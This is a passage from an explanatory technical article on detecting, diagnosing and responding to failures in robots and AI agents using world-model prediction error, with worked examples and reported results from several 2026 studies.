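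The team trained each model on only 14 videos and tested the system on 45 successes, 37 known failures and 53 unknown cases. With thresholds at the 90th percentile of the calibration scores, the system used prediction error in the compressed images to correctly classify 91% of the successes, 92% of the known failures and 91% of the unknown cases. These figures fell to 76%, 89% and 77% at the 95th percentile, and to 9%, 0% and 0% at the 100th. Higher thresholds make successes harder to recognize because a success has to exceed the failure model's threshold. In an ordinary alarm, a higher threshold makes a normal run less likely to trigger a warning. The team judged the 90th percentile best after seeing these results, so its accuracy on new videos may be lower.

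In videos about 10 seconds long, the system answered 1.8 to 3.5 seconds before a human observer, on average. A version using the Mahalanobis distance was more accurate in some tests and answered 6 to 9 seconds early. Ho and colleagues did not rely on it because it tended to overfit the calibration videos and could reject valid successes that looked different. An answer 9 seconds early in a 10-second video must also be based almost entirely on the opening frames.

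### Warning before the failure

Prediction error can be measured only after the observation arrives, which may be too late to save a falling plate. Other systems forecast the effects of the robot's planned actions and estimate whether a fault is coming. They need examples of failures because there is no error to measure yet.

*MAIA* (Qiao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) does this for tasks that depend on touch, such as inserting plugs, wiping surfaces and opening drawers. A plug that jams can look the same on camera as one that slides freely, so the world model predicts forces as well as images. The world model learns from normal runs. A small network then uses its predictions to estimate the probability of a fault in the next 50 steps, or 1.7 seconds. This network learns from recordings in which people marked the frames where each fault began and ended. The full dataset has 2,852 runs of 18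 tasks, and 1,817 of the runs contain at least one fault.

Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's accuracy on faulty windows and its accuracy on fault-free ones, so guessing gives 0.5. MAIA scored 0.765 on 13 familiar tasks, and 0.710 on five new tasks after training on 10 runs of each. Without force data, its score on familiar tasks fell to 0.665. The logpZO method, which had done well on the cable robot, scored 0.619 on familiar tasks and 0.504 on new ones, partly because harmless differences in speed or timing also count as departures from normal.

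MAIA anticipated 46.4% of the faults in familiar tasks, meaning that it gave a warning that lasted until the fault began. For these faults, the median warning came 28 steps, or 0.93 seconds, ahead.

The forecasts also improved the robot's choices. At each planning step, the robot's policy generated eight short sequences of actions, and the robot carried out the one with the lowest predicted probability of a fault. Over 30 trials of each task, this raised the success rate from 52.6% to 61.5%. The gain was largest for wiping, at 20 percentage points, but success at insertion did not improve.

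*Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) monitors longer tasks, where it may be unclear exactly when a run began to go wrong. It uses V-JEPA 2-AC, the robot model that predicts image features, to forecast the effect of the next planned actions. A second network reads the sequence of forecasts so far and gives a failure score between 0 and 1. Training this network required knowing only whether each run eventually succeeded.

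Foresight's threshold changes over the course of a task:

$$\delta_t = \mu_t + \hat q\,\sigma_t,$$

where $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and the typical variation of the score at step $t$ in successful runs, and $\hat q$ comes from conformal calibration. Suppose the score is normally 0.4 with a variation of 0.1 while a robot grasps a plate, and 0.1 with a variation of 0.02 while it carries the plate. If $\hat q$ is 3, the thresholds are 0.70 and 0.16. A score of 0.3 while carrying sounds the alarm, although a constant threshold of 0.70 would miss it.

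The team tested Foresight on three sets of simulated tasks, whose successful runs averaged 253, 1,484 and 8,557 steps. Its balanced accuracy was 0.94, 0.80 and 0.78, compared with 0.88, 0.77 and 0.64 for the best competing method on each set. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the team chose each method's false alarm limit to maximise balanced accuracy. For the longest tasks, the chosen limit allowed false alarms on 20% of successful runs, which would be far too many for most uses.

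The failure score did not always transfer from one robot policy to another. A detector trained on runs of the policy π0.5 had an AUROC of 0.94 on runs of another policy, ACT. A detector trained on ACT had an AUROC of only 0.56 on π0.5, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that π0.5 sometimes recovers from a mistake, such as missing an object and returning for it, while ACT usually fails after one. A detector trained on ACT may therefore treat a recovery as a failure.

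### How to judge an alarm

Three measurements are more useful to an operator than accuracy over whole runs: the share of faults the alarm misses, the number of false alarms per hour, and the time between a warning and the harm.

**Missed faults** need to be counted separately for each type and severity, as the crane results show. A detector that catches all 9 faults in a small test could still miss more than a quarter of such faults in use, at the 95% confidence level.

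**False alarms per hour** depend on how long runs last. If 5% of normal runs trigger a false alarm, there will be one an hour with 3-minute runs and 18 an hour with 10-second runs. As with guardrails, most alarms can be false when faults are rare. If 1 run in 100 failed, only about 7% of alarms would be real at the detection and false-alarm rates the uncertainty score achieved in the cable experiment.

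**Warning time** is useful only if it is long enough for the response. A warning 0.9 seconds ahead is enough to stop many robot arms but not to call a person. Developers should also report the share of faults that the alarm anticipated, because a detector that anticipates one fault in a hundred can still have a long median warning time. They should report false alarms too, since an alarm that sounds constantly would count as anticipating every fault. Robometer, an alternative to MAIA, anticipated 32% of the faults in familiar tasks, but its balanced accuracy was 0.512, little better than guessing.

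A lower threshold catches more faults and catches them sooner, but it also produces more false alarms. With invented numbers, a developer might measure:

| Threshold | Missed faults | False alarms per hour | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 6 | 1.2 s |
| 3 | 12% | 1 | 0.7 s |
| 4 | 30% | 0.1 | 0.2 s |

Suppose a fault occurs once every 10 hours, and the robot loses 500 points for each missed fault and 5 for each false alarm. The average loss per hour is 32.5 points at a threshold of 2, 11 at a threshold of 3, and 15.5 at a threshold of 4. If the robot needs half a second to stop, the loss at a threshold of 4 is higher than 15.5 points, because more than half of the warnings at that threshold come too late.

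## Working out what a surprise means and responding to it

An alarm shows that an observation differed from its forecast, but not why. Suppose the household robot holds a stained plate under the tap, and its camera still shows the plate dry and stained. If the tap is slow to start, the robot should wait. If the water is off, it should leave the plate and tell someone. If the camera has frozen, the robot should stop moving, because it can't see where its arm is.

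### Causes of a large error

A large error can have at least six causes, which tend to leave different signs:

| Cause | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent randomness | The model predicted a wide spread, and normal runs contain errors of this size | Observe again |
| Unfamiliar but harmless situation | The networks in an ensemble disagree, but the task still progresses | Continue slowly and save the data for training |
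| Changed dynamics | The same action produces the same error each time, and several sensors confirm it | Correct the forecast and replan; retrain if the change lasts |
| Faulty sensor | One sensor departs from its forecast while the others match theirs | Stop relying on it, move to a safe state if possible, and call a person |
| Action that did not take effect | The observation matches the forecast for doing nothing | Check, then retry once or use another method |
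| Another agent's behaviour | Something moved that the agent's own action could not have moved | Revise the forecast of the other agent and replan |

Different causes can produce the same sign. For example, a closed water valve, an arm that failed to move and a frozen camera can all produce an unchanged image of the plate. To tell them apart, the robot can look for a test whose result depends on the cause.

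Suppose closed valves are three times as common as either an arm that stayed still or a frozen camera. The unchanged image fits all three faults equally well, so the probabilities are 60% for a closed valve and 20% for each of the others. The robot then runs two tests that don't put the plate at risk. It first reads its joint sensors, which show a full movement. If they have only a 1% chance of showing this when the arm has stayed still, the probabilities become 75% for a closed valve, 0.2% for a still arm and 25% for a frozen camera. The robot then turns its camera slightly, and the image shifts as forecast. If a frozen camera has a 1% chance of producing that shift, the probability of a closed valve rises to 99%.

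### Randomness or missing knowledge

An ensemble of networks can help separate randomness from unfamiliarity. Its total variance is the average of the networks' variances, which reflects randomness, plus the variance of their means, which reflects disagreement and so suggests unfamiliarity.

Suppose five networks each predict a measurement, and the real value turns out to be 2.0. In all three cases below, the average forecast is 1.0, so the error is 1.0:

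| Predicted means | Spread of each | Randomness | Disagreement | Error in total standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.004 | 2.0 |
| 0, 2, 1, 3, −1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 2 | 0.7 |
| 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.004 | 8.5 |

In the first case, almost all the uncertainty comes from randomness, so taking another reading is sensible. In the second, the networks' predictions differ widely, which suggests a lack of data about this situation. In the third, the networks all give the same precise forecast, and it is badly wrong. Randomness is unlikely to explain that error, so the agent should look for a changed environment, a faulty sensor, a failed action or another agent.

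Agreement between networks is only weak evidence that their forecast is right, because any flaws in the recordings affect every network trained on them. The networks can also all be wrong if the surroundings changed after the recordings ended. For example, if someone has since closed a tap's supply valve, the tap looks the same, so every network will still predict running water.

### The noisy television

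Research on curiosity shows what can happen when an agent treats every large error as worth investigating. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents in 54 simulated environments with no reward except their own prediction error,

$$r_t = -\log p(\phi(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t, a_t),$$

where $\phi$ turns an observation $x$ into features. In practice, they used the squared error. This reward draws the agent towards things it can't yet predict, and it fades as the model learns. One version of the agent scored more game points than random play in 75% of the Atari games, although it never received the points as a reward.

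A television that shows random pictures defeats this method. Its next picture never becomes predictable, so the agent can keep collecting reward by watching it. Burda and colleagues found that an agent that controls the source of randomness can reward itself without making progress, and demonstrated this in a 3D maze with a television.

*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the problem back to Schmidhuber's work in 1991. The first proposed solution was to reward the agent when its errors shrink over time, rather than when they are large. In a later method, random network distillation, the agent learns to predict the output of a fixed random network for each observation, rather than what happens next. Its error on that task is the reward.

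A robot that investigates or retrains after every alarm could get stuck in the same way in front of splashing water. The developer can check whether the error on new observations falls as the model trains on more examples. If the error doesn't fall and the other sensors show nothing wrong, the model probably needs to predict a wider spread.

### Trouble that causes little error

Prediction error can miss failures that resemble the training data. If the recordings include falling plates, the model may accurately predict the rest of a fall once a plate starts to slip, so the error stays small while the plate breaks. Ho and colleagues used this effect by training a second model on known failures, so that a small error from that model identified a failure.

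Slow drift can also fail to trigger an alarm. Suppose a gripper loses 0.1% of its strength each day. After 200 days it is 18% weaker, but if the model is retrained every night, its prediction errors never reflect more than one day's loss. Comparing the gripper's performance with the predictions of a frozen copy of the original model would reveal the full change.

Averaging signed errors helps too, because random errors tend to cancel and drift does not. A constant error of 0.1 standard deviations is too small to detect in a single reading. Over 1,000 independent readings, the average has a standard error of about 0.03 standard deviations, so the drift is about three times the standard error.

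Finally, the model may correctly forecast a bad result. If it predicts that a plate will slide off a wet shelf and the plate does, there is no surprise. The agent can catch this before the plate falls only by checking the forecast for harm. Misleading sensor readings also cause no surprise if the model predicted them.

### Waiting, backing out and calling a person

Agents can recover from many errors by continuing with the task. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded runs of language agents. The agents recovered on their own from 54.8% of the errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% of those in web tasks. The median recovery took two steps on the desktop and three on the web, but the slowest took 78 and 48 steps respectively.

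About half of the desktop recoveries took two steps or fewer, so a two-step wait would resolve about 27% of all desktop errors. If outside help carries a 10-point penalty, waiting first saves about 2.7 points per error on average. The wait is worthwhile if its own penalty is smaller than that and the error does no damage in the meantime.

Recovering from only some errors was little use. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks in which they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none. Duan and colleagues also built a predictor that reads up to five recent steps and estimates whether an agent will recover. It identified between 59% and 75% of the errors that remained unresolved, depending on the agent's language model. The study didn't include any interventions, so it doesn't show whether helping in those cases would have worked. The agents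 also ran on older models, whose recovery rates for desktop errors ranged from 45.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 65.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

If a plate is slipping or a payment is about to go through, waiting is a poor choice, and the agent should first return to a state where nothing gets worse. In their survey of embodied world models, Wang and colleagues describe the robot system CycleVLA, which goes back to an earlier subtask when it anticipates a failure. Another system prepares a set of familiar future states at the start of a task and steers towards one of them if something goes wrong.

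The right safe state depends on the fault. A robot with a weak wheel may be able to drive slowly to an empty corner, but one with a frozen camera should usually hold still. A person may need minutes to respond when the robot has only seconds to act, so the robot should make itself safe before it asks for help. Its message should include the forecast, the observation and any test results, so that the person doesn't have to repeat the tests.

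### Correcting the forecast

If an error persists in the same direction, the agent can use it to correct the next forecast without retraining. An, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy*, add a correction $c_t$ to the output of a fixed model $f$. For the simple form they use in practice, their update is equivalent to a running average of past errors:

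$$\hat z_{t+1} = f(z_t,a_t) + c_t, \qquad c_{t+1} = (1-k)\,c_t + k\,\big[z_{t+1} - f(z_t,a_t)\big],$$

where $z$ is the compressed observation and $k$ sets how quickly the correction adapts.

Suppose a stiff drawer opens 2 cm less than the model predicts on every pull. With $k = 0.5$ and no correction at the start, the corrections on the first four pulls are 0, −1, −1.5 and −1.75 cm, which leaves errors of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 cm. An and colleagues prove that the error of the corrected one-step forecast approaches zero if the model's own error settles to a constant and $k$ is in a stable range.

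If the errors are independent noise, the correction makes forecasts worse because it carries old noise into each new one. With $k = 0.5$, it raises the variance of the forecast error by a third. The method is therefore better suited to errors caused by changed dynamics than to those caused by inherent randomness.

On two real robot tasks with unfamiliar starting positions, the correction reduced the mean squared prediction error by 65.4% and 76.4%. In simulated tests with other changes, the reductions were smaller, from 6.8% for sensor noise to 47.8% for lighting.

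The effect on task success is harder to isolate. The robot's policy used the forecasts to steer towards states that resembled expert demonstrations. An and colleagues also added a second component, which gives more weight to the parts of the internal state that actions can change. In three simulated tasks, the success rates were:

| Task | Policy alone | Uncorrected forecasts | Corrected forecasts | Corrected forecasts and weighting |
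|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 36% | 40% | 40% | 46% |
| Transport | 34% | 46% | 54% | 60% |
| Tool-Hang | 27% | 22% | 32% | 36% |

The correction itself therefore added 0, 8 and 10 percentage points. On the real robot, the full method raised success from 40% to 80% and from 20% to 70%, with 20 trials in each case, but these tests don't measure each component's contribution separately.

Correcting the forecast can also hide a fault from an alarm, because the error shrinks even though the drawer is still stiff. The alarm should use the uncorrected forecast or treat a large correction as a warning. AWARE, the crane monitor, avoids a similar problem by keeping its model's description of the machine fixed at the normal value.

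*FBFM* (2026) feeds new observations into a model while it is still generating a sequence of actions and predicted states. This raised the success rate by 3.0 percentage points on one robot system. The gain on another was limited, probably because a shortcut that speeds up that system weakened the effect of new observations.

### Rewriting a plan while it runs

Many robot policies choose a batch of actions at once. The policy in *CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) issues 50 actions at a time, enough for five seconds, and normally receives no new camera images until they finish. If a cup slips from the gripper after one second, the arm continues as if it still held the cup.

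CheckVLA adds a separate world model that forecasts image features up to eight steps ahead, given the upcoming actions. It restarts the forecast from every new observation. A small network turns the last 32 forecast errors into a risk score, and a conformal threshold that changes during the task limits false alarms to 5% of successful runs.

When the alarm goes off, the policy computes new actions from the current image. This takes about 0.3 seconds, during which the arm carries out three more of the old actions, so the new sequence has to continue smoothly from them. The new actions stay close to the old plan if the risk is only just above the threshold, and can differ more from it if the risk is higher.

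Liu and colleagues tested this on 50 simulated household tasks. To separate the benefit of better timing from that of more frequent planning, they compared it with a robot that replanned on a fixed schedule:

| Method | Success | Policy calls per run |
|---|---|---|
| Replan on a fixed schedule | 27.6% | 10.1 |
| Replan when the alarm sounds | 31.5% | 10.0 |
| Also match the size of the change to the risk | 34.1% | 10.0 |
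| Also remember key images from earlier in the task | 36.1% | 10.2 |

Better timing thus accounts for 3.9 of the 8.5 percentage points gained. In a test with deliberate disturbances, the alarm came early enough to allow a recovery in 77.9% of cases, compared with 48.6% for a version whose forecasts ignored the robot's actions. This shows that it helps to compare an observation with what the action should have caused.

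The type of repair also mattered. Replacing the whole remaining plan had a rescue rate of 13.2% and a harm rate of 6.8%, where harm means turning a success into a failure. Matching the change to the risk, starting from the same moments, raised the rescue rate to 16.9% and lowered the harm rate to 2.8%. Delay reduced the benefit. When the new actions took a full second to arrive, the robot succeeded in 31.4% of disturbed runs, compared with 34.0% when it finished the old batch before replanning.

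Harmless changes, such as a shaking camera or a brief obstruction, triggered false alarms in 6.5% of runs, compared with 4.8% in ordinary runs. When the training data had no examples of harmless changes, such changes triggered false alarms in 14.8% of runs. Developers can therefore train an alarm to ignore some unfamiliar situations. In this case, detection of real disturbances fell by only about one percentage point.

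Liu and colleagues also examined 140 of the remaining failures. Missed or late alarms caused 31.4%, and images that the world model could not interpret clearly caused another 18.6%. In 23.6% of cases the situation was beyond repair before new actions could arrive, and in 14.3% the policy could not produce a suitable action even with a correct alarm. The rest came from bad repairs and unnecessary interventions. All these results come from simulation.

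### When a partner changes course

If the surprise comes from another agent, the forecast about that agent needs revising. In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026) studied this in versions of Overcooked, a game in which two players share a kitchen. Their agent estimates which skill its partner is carrying out, such as washing plates or chopping. It predicts the partner's next movements for each possible skill, then updates the probability of each skill based on what the partner actually does.

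The agent interrupts its work when its partner's recent movements are too unlikely given the agent's best estimate of what the partner is doing. Suppose the agent is 97% sure that its partner is washing plates and 3% sure that the partner is cooking. The chance of a step towards the stove is 10% if the partner is washing and 80% if the partner is cooking. After one such step, the probability that the partner is washing is still 80%, but after two it is only 34%. The chance of a partner who is washing taking both steps is 1%, so with a threshold of 5%, the agent would keep working after the first step and interrupt its work after the second.

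The comparison has to use the old estimate, because if the agent updated its belief first, cooking would become the best estimate and the steps towards the stove would no longer look surprising. The agent also replans only if its old estimate was stable and confident, and it waits a while between interruptions, because a single odd step may just be a way around an obstacle.

Goel and colleagues compared this trigger with three others, using the same language model as planner. The table shows the average reward, with the number of replans per game in brackets, for three of the nine settings:

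| Setting | Contradiction | Every 10 steps | Partner finishes a skill or holds an item | Language model decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open kitchen, plating and washing partners | 1,533 (2.0) | 1,490 (43) | 1,510 (169) | 1,480 (119) |
| Open kitchen, cooking partners | 337 (1.8) | 515 (15) | 304 (50) | 403 (34) |
| Ring kitchen, plating and washing partners | 663 (1.6) | 695 (67) | 629 (107) | 721 (97) |

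The contradiction trigger often achieved a similar reward with far fewer replans, but replanning every ten steps scored much higher with cooking partners in the open kitchen. Rewards varied greatly between games, so the small differences mean little.

A correct belief about the partner did not guarantee a suitable response. In the open kitchen, the new agent identified the partner's skill 79% of the time, and an earlier planner, ProAgent, did so 78% of the time. But when its belief was right, ProAgent still chose or continued an unsuitable skill 41% of the time, compared with 20% for the new agent. The new agent's method is limited to a fixed list of skills. It also predicts the partner's movements with the agent's own controller, so a partner with unusual habits could appear to contradict a correct belief.

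### Retraining after an alarm

If the change is permanent, the policy and the model may both need retraining. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2026) describes a system that starts this retraining automatically. It uses DreamerV3, a version of Dreamer, to forecast 15 steps ahead, then averages the observation errors and the reward errors separately. If either average moves more than three standard deviations from its recent mean, the robot starts retraining both the world model and the policy while it keeps operating.

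The system ends the training when the reward, the prediction errors and several internal training measures have all settled. It checks all of them because a world model that hasn't yet learned the new conditions can stop the policy from improving.

In simulation, a walking figure recovered most of its performance within 10,000 steps, about two minutes, after one joint lost half its gear ratio. A four-legged robot took about four minutes to walk steadily again after the motors in one leg dropped to a third of their speed. In one failed run, the measures never settled and the system ended the attempt.

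Domberg and Schildbach also moved a policy from simulation to a real model car. At first the car often drove too close to the walls and crashed. It drove steadily after about eight minutes of training, but took roughly 40,000 steps to approach the reward it had earned in simulation. They then put socks on its rear wheels to reduce their grip. The reward fell by about 20%, but the observation error averaged over all measurements hardly changed. The average hid a clear peak in the error for the car's turning speed, so an alarm should check important measurements separately.

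These tests show that the robots could adapt, but they didn't compare them with robots that learned continuously, so they don't show how much the trigger helped. Learning from crashes is unacceptable for many machines. Domberg and Schildbach suggest that an inspection robot with a damaged joint might adapt only enough to reach a safe area and wait for a mechanic, whereas a rover on another planet would have to continue.

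Retraining can also teach the model that a fault is normal. After the four-legged robot adapted, the loss that measures how well the model predicts its own internal state fell below its level before the damage. The leg was still weak, but the model had learned to predict its effects. A frozen camera is an even worse case, because a model can reduce its image error to zero by learning to predict the same picture forever. Developers can guard against this in several ways:

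1. Find the cause before training starts. A faulty sensor needs repair, and its data should stay out of the training set.
2. Store everything recorded since the alarm separately until a person has labelled it.
3. Keep a frozen copy of the original model and its alarm threshold, and run it alongside the new model.
4. Test the new model on a fixed set of older runs that includes rare failures.
5. Keep the fault on record until someone repairs it, even if the new model no longer finds it surprising.

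Wang and colleagues warn that a model that updates itself can forget rare events and absorb the biases of its current policy. Step 4 addresses this risk. Domberg and Schildbach train only on data from after the change, because old recordings might lead the car with socks to keep cornering too fast. Developers who do the same can still use the old recordings for testing.

### Writing down the expected result of a command

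A language agent can make a simple forecast before it runs a command:

1. Write down what the command should change, what it should leave alone, and how to check both.
2. Run the command.
3. Run checks that change nothing, and compare the results with the written values, using a program where possible.
4. If they differ, find out why before running the next command.

Suppose an agent has to free disk space by deleting log files more than 30 days old. The comparison might be:

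| Check | Expected | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Log files older than 30 days | 0 | 0 |
| Newer log files | 12 | 12 |
| Free disk space | 2 GB more | No change |

The delete command prints nothing and the right files are gone, but the task of freeing disk space has failed. On Linux, a deleted file keeps taking up space while a program still has it open, so the agent should look for such a program instead of deleting more files. If the agent had written only "the command will succeed", it would have found no mismatch. Writing the expectation beforehand also prevents the agent from adjusting it to fit the result.

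If a model wrongly predicts that an impossible action will succeed, the prediction can mislead the agent into trying it. But the agent can then detect the failure by comparing the prediction with what it observes, provided the prediction is specific enough to check.

The evidence that this procedure catches errors is thin and indirect. In the runs that Duan and colleagues studied, agents that visibly recognised an error usually did so about one step after it began, but they left 678 of the 1,403 errors unresolved. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, examined language agents playing games whose rules they had to discover. In 119 successful runs, the agents accepted 593 wrong conclusions about the rules and later corrected 451 of them, or 76%. The rate is probably lower for agents in general, because this figure excludes failed runs. Many of the agents'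 actions tested a specific hypothesis, which resembles comparing a result with an expectation. However, neither study compared agents that wrote down expected results with agents that did not.
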